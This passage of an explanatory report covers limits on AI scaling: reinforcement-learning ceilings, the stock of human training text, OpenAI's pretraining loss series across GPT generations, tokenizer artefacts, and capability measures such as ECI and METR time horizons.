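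*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the floor on a model's loss into a part that more context can resolve and a part that depends on someone's free choice. For example, a model predicting the reply to an email does better if it can read the earlier messages, but no context would reveal which of two equally good phrases the writer will pick. Increasing the model's size or the amount of training text lowers neither part. When loss flattens, a developer may therefore still make progress by giving the model more relevant information.

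### The ceilings of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a more obvious limit, because developers usually measure it by the share of problems a model solves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how that share rises with compute. In most of their experiments they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers, then tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. An S-shaped curve fitted the results better than a power law:

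R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Three hypothetical methods show the difference between approaching a ceiling faster and raising it. All start at a 20% pass rate with B = 1.

| Method | C_mid (GPU-hours) | Ceiling | Pass rate at 10,000 GPU-hours | At 100,000 | At 1,000,000 |
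|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 10,000 | 60% | 40.0% | 56.4% | 59.6% |
| Faster | 5,000 | 60% | 46.7% | 58.1% | 59.8% |
| Higher ceiling | 20,000 | 70% | 36.7% | 61.7% | 69.0% |

The method with the higher ceiling looks worst in a small experiment, so a lab that relied on short runs might later conclude that reinforcement learning had stopped working at 60%.

Khatri and colleagues found examples of both. The single repair with the largest effect was computing the model's final layer more precisely, which raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. One set of chips generates the model's attempts and another updates its parameters, and rounding makes them compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Replacing DAPO, a common training objective, with either of two newer ones also raised the ceiling substantially. So did larger batches of problems and a longer answer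 limit (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000), although both slowed progress at first. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

Other changes mostly brought the model to the same ceiling sooner. The clearest example is a system that sends updated parameters to the generating chips while they are still working, so fewer chips sit idle. Changing how the rewards were scaled had little effect on the ceiling or on how fast the model reached it.

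The division is less clear than these single experiments suggest. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe and then reversed them one at a time, the ceiling hardly moved, and most of the differences were in speed. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place, though it still helped the larger one. Several of the changes apparently fix the same instability, so each helps less once another is in place. The ceiling also varied by about two percentage points either way across three repeated runs, so small differences mean little. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) accordingly lists the design of the training objective among the choices that mainly affect speed. It says that better problems, more reliable grading and changes of architecture should raise the ceiling.

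Researchers disagree about how well these ceilings can be located. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and correctly predicted the next 50,000, but that is only a doubling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau appears only late in training, far beyond what most researchers can afford. Before then, a formula with no ceiling, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, fits about as well as one with a ceiling. Both formulas predicted mathematics scores reliably up to twice the compute used for fitting and did worse on coding and planning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also reports that the ceilings of its S-shaped curves can't be identified without very long runs.

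A ceiling of 61% also applies only to one model, one recipe and one set of problems. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* finds that models with lower pretraining loss get higher scores after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and that this relationship tightens as the amount grows. Better pretraining seems to raise the scores that reinforcement learning can reach. If so, a stall in pretraining would eventually hold back reinforcement learning too, unless developers kept finding better problems and training methods.

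### The stock of human text

If text runs out, the last term of the Chinchilla formula stops shrinking, however many chips a developer buys. The best-known estimate of when that could happen is from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), whose updated version uses figures up to 2024. The paper multiplies the estimated number of pages in Google's index by the average amount of text on a page, which gives about 510 trillion tokens (95% interval 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion). The whole web, including private messages and closed social networks, might hold about 3,100 trillion.

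Not all of this is usable. From studies of filtering, Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could train on 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without much harm. But developers can also train a model on the same text several times, which the paper counted as multiplying the stock by three to five. Using a fifth of 510 trillion tokens four times gives about 400 trillion, close to the paper's central estimate of the effective stock.

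The largest training sets known when the paper was written held around 10 trillion tokens, and sizes had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. The paper's median date for using up the stock is 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. The training run that used it up would take about 5e28 FLOP, or 2,500 times Ord's figure for GPT-4. Developers who train smaller models on more text would reach the limit about a year earlier.

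DeepMind's fit gives a rough estimate of how much reducible loss would remain when human text runs out. With 400 trillion tokens and an infinitely large model, the text penalty would still be 0.028, about a fifth of the reducible loss at 1e25 FLOP. The re-fit gives 0.0095, or a tenth. Under either fit, pretraining could remove most of the reducible loss before human text runs out. However, both fits describe the text that DeepMind used in 2022, and the last few hundred trillion tokens on the web are probably worse.

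Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would probably find ways around the shortage. Paying people to write would be too expensive. Ten million people typing eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Using private messages and social media posts would violate people's privacy and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Better methods could help more, because part of algorithmic progress is learning the same thing from less text.

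Averaging the predictions of several models could also lower loss without new text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared the errors that similar models share with the disagreements that averaging removes. In Delphi, a family of public models, halving the shared errors takes a model about 8 times larger, while halving the disagreements takes one 32 times larger. Averaging should therefore remove a growing share of the reducible loss as models grow. The exact share depends on the loss floor, which is uncertain, and running several models takes more compute than running one.

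The most discussed alternative is synthetic text, which is text written by a model. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or more than 36 trillion a year, so quantity is no obstacle. The danger is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of other models lose the variety of human writing. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested this by training more than 1,000 models. Rephrasing existing web pages caused no decline at foreseeable scales, and mixtures with about 30% rephrased text tended to work best. By contrast, training only on textbooks that a model wrote from scratch led to notably higher losses on many kinds of text, and mixtures containing these textbooks showed patterns that the theory of collapse predicts. Using a much larger model to generate the text did not reliably help.

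Rephrasing works partly because the facts still come from people. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) builds on this by training the rephrasing model to stay faithful to a human source and to produce text that helps the particular model that will learn from it. This yields more useful training text from a limited stock but adds no knowledge that the stock lacks. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers, so models can produce correct material that no person has written. Villalobos and colleagues thought it much less clear whether models could do the same for ordinary prose. The stock of text therefore limits what models can learn about the world more than it limits how well they can calculate or write code.

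### How much efficiency remains

Calculating how much algorithmic progress is left would require knowing the best possible training method. Physics sets a minimum energy for some computations, which limits chips, but it doesn't determine how many operations are needed to learn a language. Researchers have therefore turned to the human brain, the only system known to reach human ability.

Any rough comparison of the computation used by the brain and by GPT-4 depends heavily on how many operations a second the brain is assumed to do. If it does the equivalent of 1e15, it does 1e24 in 30 years, or about a billion seconds, which is a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute. If the true figure is 1e13 a second, the gap grows to 2,000-fold. If it is 1e17, the brain has used five times as much computation as GPT-4's training. The comparison favours the brain more for text. Someone who takes in 20,000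 words a day meets about 180 million tokens in 20 years, and a training set of 10 trillion tokens is about 55,000 times larger. But people also learn by seeing and touching, and evolution has shaped the brain they start with, so neither ratio measures how much a better algorithm could save.

The brain's efficiency need not be the limit either. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 paper by Davidson and Houlden of Forethought, includes possible gains beyond it in its estimate. They asked various people how efficiency could rise above the brain's level and how large each gain might be, then had others review the answers. Some specific improvements were fairly easy to estimate roughly, but a reviewer pointed out that there could be further fundamental improvements nobody had listed, so they added an allowance for everything else. Davidson calls that allowance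 "especially ungrounded" and the estimates of the final limits "especially speculative", but he included it because leaving it out would have biased the total downward.

Efficiency grows exponentially, so even very large disagreements about how much improvement remains lead to moderate differences in when it would run out. The table shows how long different amounts of remaining gains would last if efficiency kept improving at a constant rate.

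| Room for improvement | Time left at threefold a year | Time left at tenfold a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 3 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 12.6 years | 6 years |
| 1,000,000,000-fold | 18.9 years | 9 years |

Algorithmic progress in pretraining is usually estimated at threefold a year. At that rate, even the smallest amount of remaining improvement in the table would last into the early 2030s. But the rate is unlikely to stay constant right up to the limit. If the remaining improvements are harder to find than the earlier ones, progress will slow well before it reaches the limit, unless research effort grows fast enough to compensate.

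## How much each GPT generation improved on the last

OpenAI raised training compute far less between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and its models' pretraining loss hardly changed. Yet the finished models improved about as much per year as before. In 2026 the loss began to fall quickly, while capability scores kept rising at roughly the same pace.

### OpenAI's loss series

According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI's test set is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, held out of training. The chart from November 2026 covers 13 models, but OpenAI's text gives approximate values for only three of them: 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model.

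Other companies have supplied some of the missing information. Kaplan compared several OpenAI models in his reply, and *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply by IT之家, gives the models' losses. Mustafa Suleyman, quoted on thezvi, places GPT-5.6 Sol in the same range as a Microsoft model that scores 0.819.

| Base model | Loss | Perplexity | Equivalent probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
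| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.82 | 2.27 | 44% |
| Recent model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

The last column translates each loss into a more familiar unit. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have the same loss as GPT-4:

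e^(−0.91) ≈ 0.40

Pachocki doesn't name the model at 0.76, but it is probably GPT-6.2, which press readings of the chart put at 0.761. The same readings put GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 at 0.871 and an unreleased model at 0.732. OpenAI's text confirms only the rounded 0.76, so the other readings are provisional.

The loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Epoch AI dates GPT-3.5 from March 2022, a year before GPT-4, so the loss fell by about 0.08 per year. It barely fell between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and thezvi sees little difference even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The loss then fell by about 0.14 in less than a year, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

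GPT-3 isn't in the series. Pachocki explains that skill at predicting code is a poor measure of the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the text OpenAI trained them on.

Part of the flat stretch reflects OpenAI's choice of which base models to build on. GPT-4.5 had reached a loss of 0.876 by February 2025, but o3, released two months later, used a base model with a higher loss of 0.902. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.034 in just under two years, or about 0.017 a year, so OpenAI's pretraining was still improving, though slowly.

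### How sharp the break in 2026 was

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series of losses, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 per year before the break and 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit, so it doesn't contribute to the steeper slope.

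The press readings agree with this slope. At 0.156 a year, a fall from 0.871 to 0.761 takes about eight and a half months:

(0.871 − 0.761) ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.71 years

That is roughly the time between GPT-5.3's release in February and the end of the series.

The factor of seven depends on averaging a fast period with a slow one. The pace of 2026 is only about twice that of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but dozens of times that of the step from GPT-4 to o3, when the loss fell by less than 0.01 in two years. The steeper line also covers less than ten months, so one unusually good base model can shift the average a great deal.

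Raschka (2026) welcomed the chart in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* as evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining has not plateaued. The evidence for 2026 supports him, although people who thought in 2025 that OpenAI's pretraining had slowed were right about the models they could use.

### Whether the pattern is an artefact

A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could have caused the measurement artefact that Ord suspects. According to thezvi, OpenAI switched from the cl100k tokenizer to o200k with GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for the switch. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it can cover the same text with fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict because it contains more text.

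Suppose that the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one splits it into 950. The total error over the file is the loss multiplied by the number of tokens:

GPT-4: 1,000 × 0.91 = 910

o3: 950 × 0.902 ≈ 857

The loss per token fell by less than 1%, but the error over the whole file fell by almost 6%. In this example, the tokenizer hides most of the progress made between GPT-4 and o3.

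Failing to correct for the change of tokenizer would therefore make progress from 2023 to 2025 look slower than it was and exaggerate the acceleration that followed, but it would not create the drop in 2026. In the example, the corrected pace from GPT-4 to o3 is about 0.025 a year in old tokens, and the 2026 pace is about 0.148, still about six times as fast. Only another change of tokenizer, to one with shorter tokens, could have produced a false drop in 2026, and there is no evidence of one.

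A small test set is a weaker explanation. OpenAI admits that the set is small, according to thezvi, so the gap of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 may be due to chance. But every model is tested on the same text, so unusually difficult code would raise all the losses together and leave the differences between models mostly intact. Chance is unlikely to produce a fall of 0.14 spread over several models in a row.

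A more serious problem is that all the text is code from one company. A model trained on more code, or on code in a similar style, would predict it better without necessarily improving on history or ordinary conversation, and developers had strong commercial reasons to add code to their training data in these years. OpenAI has not published the same series for general text, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall is specific to programming.

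With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base on the same set and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman says the model uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's, which makes the figures directly comparable. If OpenAI's losses were low because copies of the test code had leaked into its training data, a model trained elsewhere should not have come so close. The result doesn't rule out a general shift towards code in the training data, because both companies may have made one.

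Kaplan's chart shows that Anthropic's loss also falls over time, but it can't confirm the size of OpenAI's break because the two companies use different test text. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers who point out that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy. A model that predicts human writing well also predicts common human mistakes.

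The break in 2026 is probably real, though its size is uncertain. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing total error per byte of text, results on text other than code, and the training compute of each model.

### The same drop under two floors

Total loss fell by about 16% from o3 (0.902) to the recent model (0.76). How much this latest drop matters depends heavily on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's test set, which Pachocki doesn't know. The table shows how much of the reducible loss each step removed under two assumed values of the irreducible loss.

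| Step | Fall in loss | Reducible loss removed, floor 0.5 | Reducible loss removed, floor 0.7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 0.08 | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-4 to o3 | 0.008 | 2% | 4% |
| o3 to the recent model | 0.142 | 35% | 70% |

If the floor is 0.5, OpenAI closed about a third of the remaining gap to it and has 0.26 to go. If the floor is 0.7, OpenAI closed more than two-thirds of the gap and has only 0.06 to go. At METR's recent slope, that gap would close in less than five months, so the curve would have to flatten almost immediately.

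Pachocki, who leads OpenAI's research, evidently thinks the floor is lower than 0.7, because he expects new abilities when models reach about 0.68 to 0.70. This is a prediction rather than a measurement. If the next few base models fall steadily through 0.70, they will rule out the higher floor. If they cluster just above it, outsiders will not know at first whether OpenAI is near the floor or has paused again, as it did after GPT-4.

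### Compute in each generation

Training compute grew much less regularly than the version numbers suggest. The figures for GPT-3 and GPT-4 are Ord's, and the GPT-4.5 figure is based on its tenfold increase in pretraining compute over GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6e25 FLOP but labels this figure speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
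| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 3e23 | 0.015× |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2e25 | 1× |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 2e26 | about 10× |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6e25 | about 3× |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | not published | unknown |

On these estimates, GPT-5 used about a third as much compute as GPT-4.5. It would still have used less even if the figure for GPT-5 were too low by a factor of two. By the same estimates, compute grew about threefold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, compared with almost 70-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

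A shortage of chips explains part of this, and the results of reasoning models explain much of the rest. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, two months before it released GPT-4.5. According to IT之家, o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version of the capability index, and GPT-4.5 scores 137. OpenAI therefore already had evidence that reinforcement learning on an existing base model could beat a much larger pretraining run.

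Reinforcement learning also takes less compute with a smaller base model. The model must generate a large number of attempts, often thousands of tokens long, and the compute for each token rises with the number of active parameters. With a tenth as many active parameters, a developer can generate roughly ten times as many attempts for the same compute. A smaller model also saves compute after release, since reasoning models write long answers for users too.

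GPT-4.5 gives a rough way to ask whether compute alone could explain the losses of 2026. Ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4 came with a fall of 0.034. If every further tenfold increase brought the same fall, getting from 0.876 to 0.76 would take about 2,600 times the compute of GPT-4.5:

10^(0.116 ÷ 0.034) ≈ 2,600

Nobody could have done that by 2026. If OpenAI's training compute grew fivefold a year, as the whole field's has, it would have risen only about 15-fold since GPT-4.5. Better methods and data would have had to supply the remaining factor of about 170, which would be extraordinarily fast algorithmic progress.

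The tokenizer could overturn this result. Suppose again that the new one uses 5% fewer tokens, that GPT-4.5 uses it and that the chart doesn't correct for it. GPT-4's loss would then be 0.958 per new token, and the tenfold increase would have come with a fall of 0.082. Reaching 0.76 would take only a 26-fold increase:

10^(0.116 ÷ 0.082) ≈ 26

Compute growth of 15-fold would account for most of that and leave less than a factor of two for methods and data. Both calculations are crude, because they assume that loss falls by a fixed amount each time compute doubles, and they attribute to compute any gains from what OpenAI learned about training between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. But a 5% difference in the number of tokens is enough to change the conclusion from a historic advance in methods to a gain that came mostly from a larger budget.

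OpenAI has not said how much compute went into GPT-6, or how much of the fall in loss came from compute rather than research. It had already replaced its base model before GPT-6. thezvi's *GPT-5.5* reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, used a new base model codenamed Spud. Its loss was close to that of GPT-4.5. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.5 generated tokens as fast as GPT-5.4, although larger models are often slower. OpenAI may therefore have learned to reach GPT-4.5's loss with a model that was cheaper to run, but speed also depends on chips and software.

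Figures from Anthropic show that a leading developer didn't need enormous training runs to keep improving its models. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. That is less than half the estimate for GPT-4.5. A few of the Claude models may still have been much larger, and we can't infer OpenAI's training compute from Anthropic's.

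### What the finished models gained

No single benchmark covers GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 well. Most tests on which GPT-3 scored above chance were too easy by the time GPT-5 came out. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 93% on MMLU, and o4-mini had reached 99% on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks. Epoch AI therefore compared each new model with its predecessor on tests that were prominent at the time and that the older model struggled with. It found dramatic gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

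That method nearly guarantees a large gain, since researchers keep a test in use only while models can still improve on it. Epoch AI calls its approach naive and the choice of tests subjective. It also had to use later versions of GPT-4 for some tests, including one from April 2024, so it probably understated the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The comparison is good evidence against the claim that GPT-5 barely improved on GPT-4, but it can't show which step was larger.

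METR's time horizon offers a common scale. GPT-4's was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. OpenAI took 2.75 years over the first step and 2.4 over the next, so the yearly rates are nearly identical:

36^(1 ÷ 2.75) ≈ 3.7

25^(1 ÷ 2.4) ≈ 3.8

The 25-fold figure now looks low. After METR revised its tasks, *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes, about a 61-fold gain. A later correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, which could reduce the gain to about 49-fold. On either figure, ability grew at least as fast from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as METR's original numbers suggest it did in the previous generation.

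Scores on the ECI extend the comparison to GPT-6. GPT-4 has 125.8 points, GPT-5 has 150 and GPT-6 Astra, the first model of the GPT-6 series, has 167. The gap was therefore about 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 17 from GPT-5 to GPT-6. But OpenAI released GPT-6 only 13 months after GPT-5:

24.2 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 10 points a year

17 ÷ 1.07 ≈ 16 points a year

These scores come from more than one edition of the index, which Epoch AI recalculates as results come in, but this matters little. GPT-5 defines the 150-point mark, and Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scores 153.99 in Epoch AI's study of the 2024 speed-up and 153.43 in its later table. Ordinary uncertainty is larger than that difference, with an interval for GPT-5 of 147.3 to 156.3 in the later table.

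| Step | Years | Training compute | Loss on OpenAI's code | Time horizon | ECI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 2.75 | about 70× | no useful figure | 36× | no figure |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 2.4 | about 3× | little change | 25×, or 49–61× as revised | +24 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 | 1.1 | unknown | down by roughly 0.08–0.14 | no figure | +17 |

The last entry for loss assumes that GPT-5's base was close to GPT-4o's and that GPT-6's lay between those of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2.

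Intermediate releases split these gaps into smaller steps. In one edition of the index, Epoch AI gives 129.25 to the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, 137.52 to GPT-4.1 and 150 to GPT-5. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 158.63, about halfway from GPT-5 to GPT-6. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release. The next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months.

### Testing for acceleration

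The faster rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 does not necessarily mean that progress is still accelerating. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI tried eight curves on each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a particular date. A more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a simpler one of the same type, so the researchers judged the curves by their predictions. They fitted each curve to the early models' scores, predicted the scores of later models, then added one more model and repeated the process. They mainly compared the curves' average error over the following six months. They also prepared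 the data in four ways, partly to check that more frequent releases weren't creating a false speed-up.

Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate lines described them best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend steadily upwards also predicted well, so the study can't establish a precise growth rate. It also can't show whether progress will keep speeding up or has moved to a faster but constant pace.

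WeirdML V2 was the exception, with a single straight line fitting its results best. Models taking this test get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. One interpretation is that progress accelerated mainly in the kinds of work developers trained for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, so the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to grade.

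Later data support the faster but constant pace better. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. In an earlier study, Epoch AI dated the speed-up to April 2024 and found a similar speed-up of 40% in METR's time horizon in October 2024. Both dates are well before the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss.

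### Why capability rose while loss stood still

According to IT之家, Kaplan compared each base model's loss with the finished model's score on AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. This comparison is the clearest evidence of what kept capability rising.

| Model | Loss of base model | AECI |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
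| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the ECI, although their losses differed by 0.002. That gain is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model and scored 10 points above GPT-4o, but 12 points below o3. Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, yet their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

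Post-training, especially the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models, therefore accounts for most of the gain at OpenAI between 2023 and 2025. Post-training can raise a model's ability without changing its loss, because OpenAI measures the loss only on text the model did not write. A reasoning model writes its own text, which it can use to store intermediate results, detect errors and try other approaches.

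Suppose that a problem takes ten steps and that a model gets each one right 95% of the time. It solves the whole problem about 60% of the time:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

If reinforcement learning teaches the model to catch and repair half of its errors, each step succeeds 97.5% of the time, and the model solves the problem 78% of the time:

0.975^10 ≈ 0.78

Its base model may be no better than before at predicting the next token of a file.

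Models also improved without longer reasoning. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers, scored about 8 points more on the ECI than GPT-4o had five months earlier. Better fine-tuning and data chosen for coding may explain that gain, though OpenAI hasn't published enough to show how much each contributed. Epoch AI can't use the trend lines to separate the causes of reasoning models' gains either, because developers began using more reinforcement learning, longer answers and more compute per answer within the same few months.

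In 2026 the mismatch was the opposite, with capability rising less than the fall in loss implied. GPT-6 scored about 13 points higher on the ECI than GPT-5.2. It would have gained roughly 30 to 50 points if capability had tracked loss as it did between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, when loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by about 10 points. Part of the fall in loss may be specific to OpenAI's code, and the ECI may not capture some new abilities if its tests have become too easy.

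In a note of 5 December, summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers offered another possible explanation for why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend when the ECI did not. They suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. From 2023 to 2025, models may have learned to make much better use of long answers while their next-token predictions stayed about the same. In 2026 the predictions improved quickly, but if skill at using long answers grew more slowly than before, overall capability could have stayed on its previous trend. METR presents this as a hypothesis and has reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

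## Whether smaller measured gains mean smaller practical gains

OpenAI's losses and capability scores diverged partly because post-training raises ability without lowering the loss. But even two measures of the same ability can show different trends, because their units differ. Shrinking gains on a measure indicate diminishing progress only if every unit is worth the same.

### The same progress in four units

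Suppose a model assigns a 96% probability to the correct next step of a task and takes that step 96% of the time, and that its error rate halves every year.

| Year | Correct steps | Loss per step | Logistic score | Steps in a row completed half the time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 96% | 0.041 | 3.18 | 17 |
| 1 | 98% | 0.020 | 3.89 | 34 |
| 2 | 99% | 0.010 | 4.60 | 69 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 0.005 | 5.29 | 138 |

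A benchmark of single steps would show a slowdown, with yearly gains of 2 percentage points, then 1, then a half. The loss per step also falls by less each year. The logistic score, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, rises steadily by about 0.7 a year. The number of steps the model can complete in a row half the time doubles every year, so the yearly gain grows from 17 steps to 69. On a logarithmic axis, the doubling would be a straight line.

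The ECI works much like the logistic score. It assumes that a model's results on each test follow a particular S-shaped curve, on which moving from 50% to 73% takes about the same gain in capability as moving from 88% to 95%. Other S-shaped curves could also fit the results, and they would keep the models in much the same order but space them differently. A straight line on the ECI therefore shows that models keep passing harder tests at a regular pace, but it doesn't show that each year's gain is equally useful.

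Time horizons can make the same history look far more dramatic. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates, which run from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The previous leader, GPT-5.2, came out two months before Opus 4.6 and had a time horizon of six hours. Those two months added as many hours as all the years before them, but only one doubling, compared with nine and a half between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2.

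Even that one doubling is uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

### How small errors add up over a long task

The last column of the table uses a formula from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes H steps without a mistake with probability p^H. Setting this to one half gives the longest task that it finishes half the time:

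H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 69

ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.995) ≈ 138

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months. Such exponential growth is compatible with ever smaller gains in accuracy. Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete, so a model that began at 99% accuracy per step could keep up that pace by reaching 99.5% after seven months and 99.75% after fourteen.

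The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout the task and that a single mistake ruins the result. To see how real models behave, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total.

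With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts by turn 15. A constant accuracy would have to be as low as 95.5% to produce that result:

0.5^(1/15) ≈ 0.955

Accuracy must therefore have fallen as the task went on. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink. However, the researchers had at most four sizes from any family and declined to fit a scaling law.

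They then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors a model's history contained, the more new ones it made, so errors are not independent. Models with over 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfectly accurate for 100 turns when their history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not get worse, even when every previous answer was wrong.

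Reasoning also let models do much more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% success, while Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. If errors were independent, these lengths would imply per-step accuracies of 99.990% and 99.948%, so a test of single steps would barely distinguish the two models, even though GPT-5 could handle a task about five times as long.

Adding numbers from a list is much simpler than most work. Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, where several plans may be correct and workers can often fix their mistakes. The formula would be too pessimistic if the model could fix its mistakes. But a task may contain one step that the model can't do at all, in which case making fewer mistakes on the others won't help.

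METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that uneven difficulty matters a great deal. The model's time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, then a record, but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes:

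289 × ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5) ≈ 93

The measured value is less than a third of that. Both horizons are based on few tasks, but a gap this large suggests that some short tasks were hard for the model and some long ones easy. The same model could therefore be reported as showing record progress or none, depending on which horizon is used.

### Loss and new abilities

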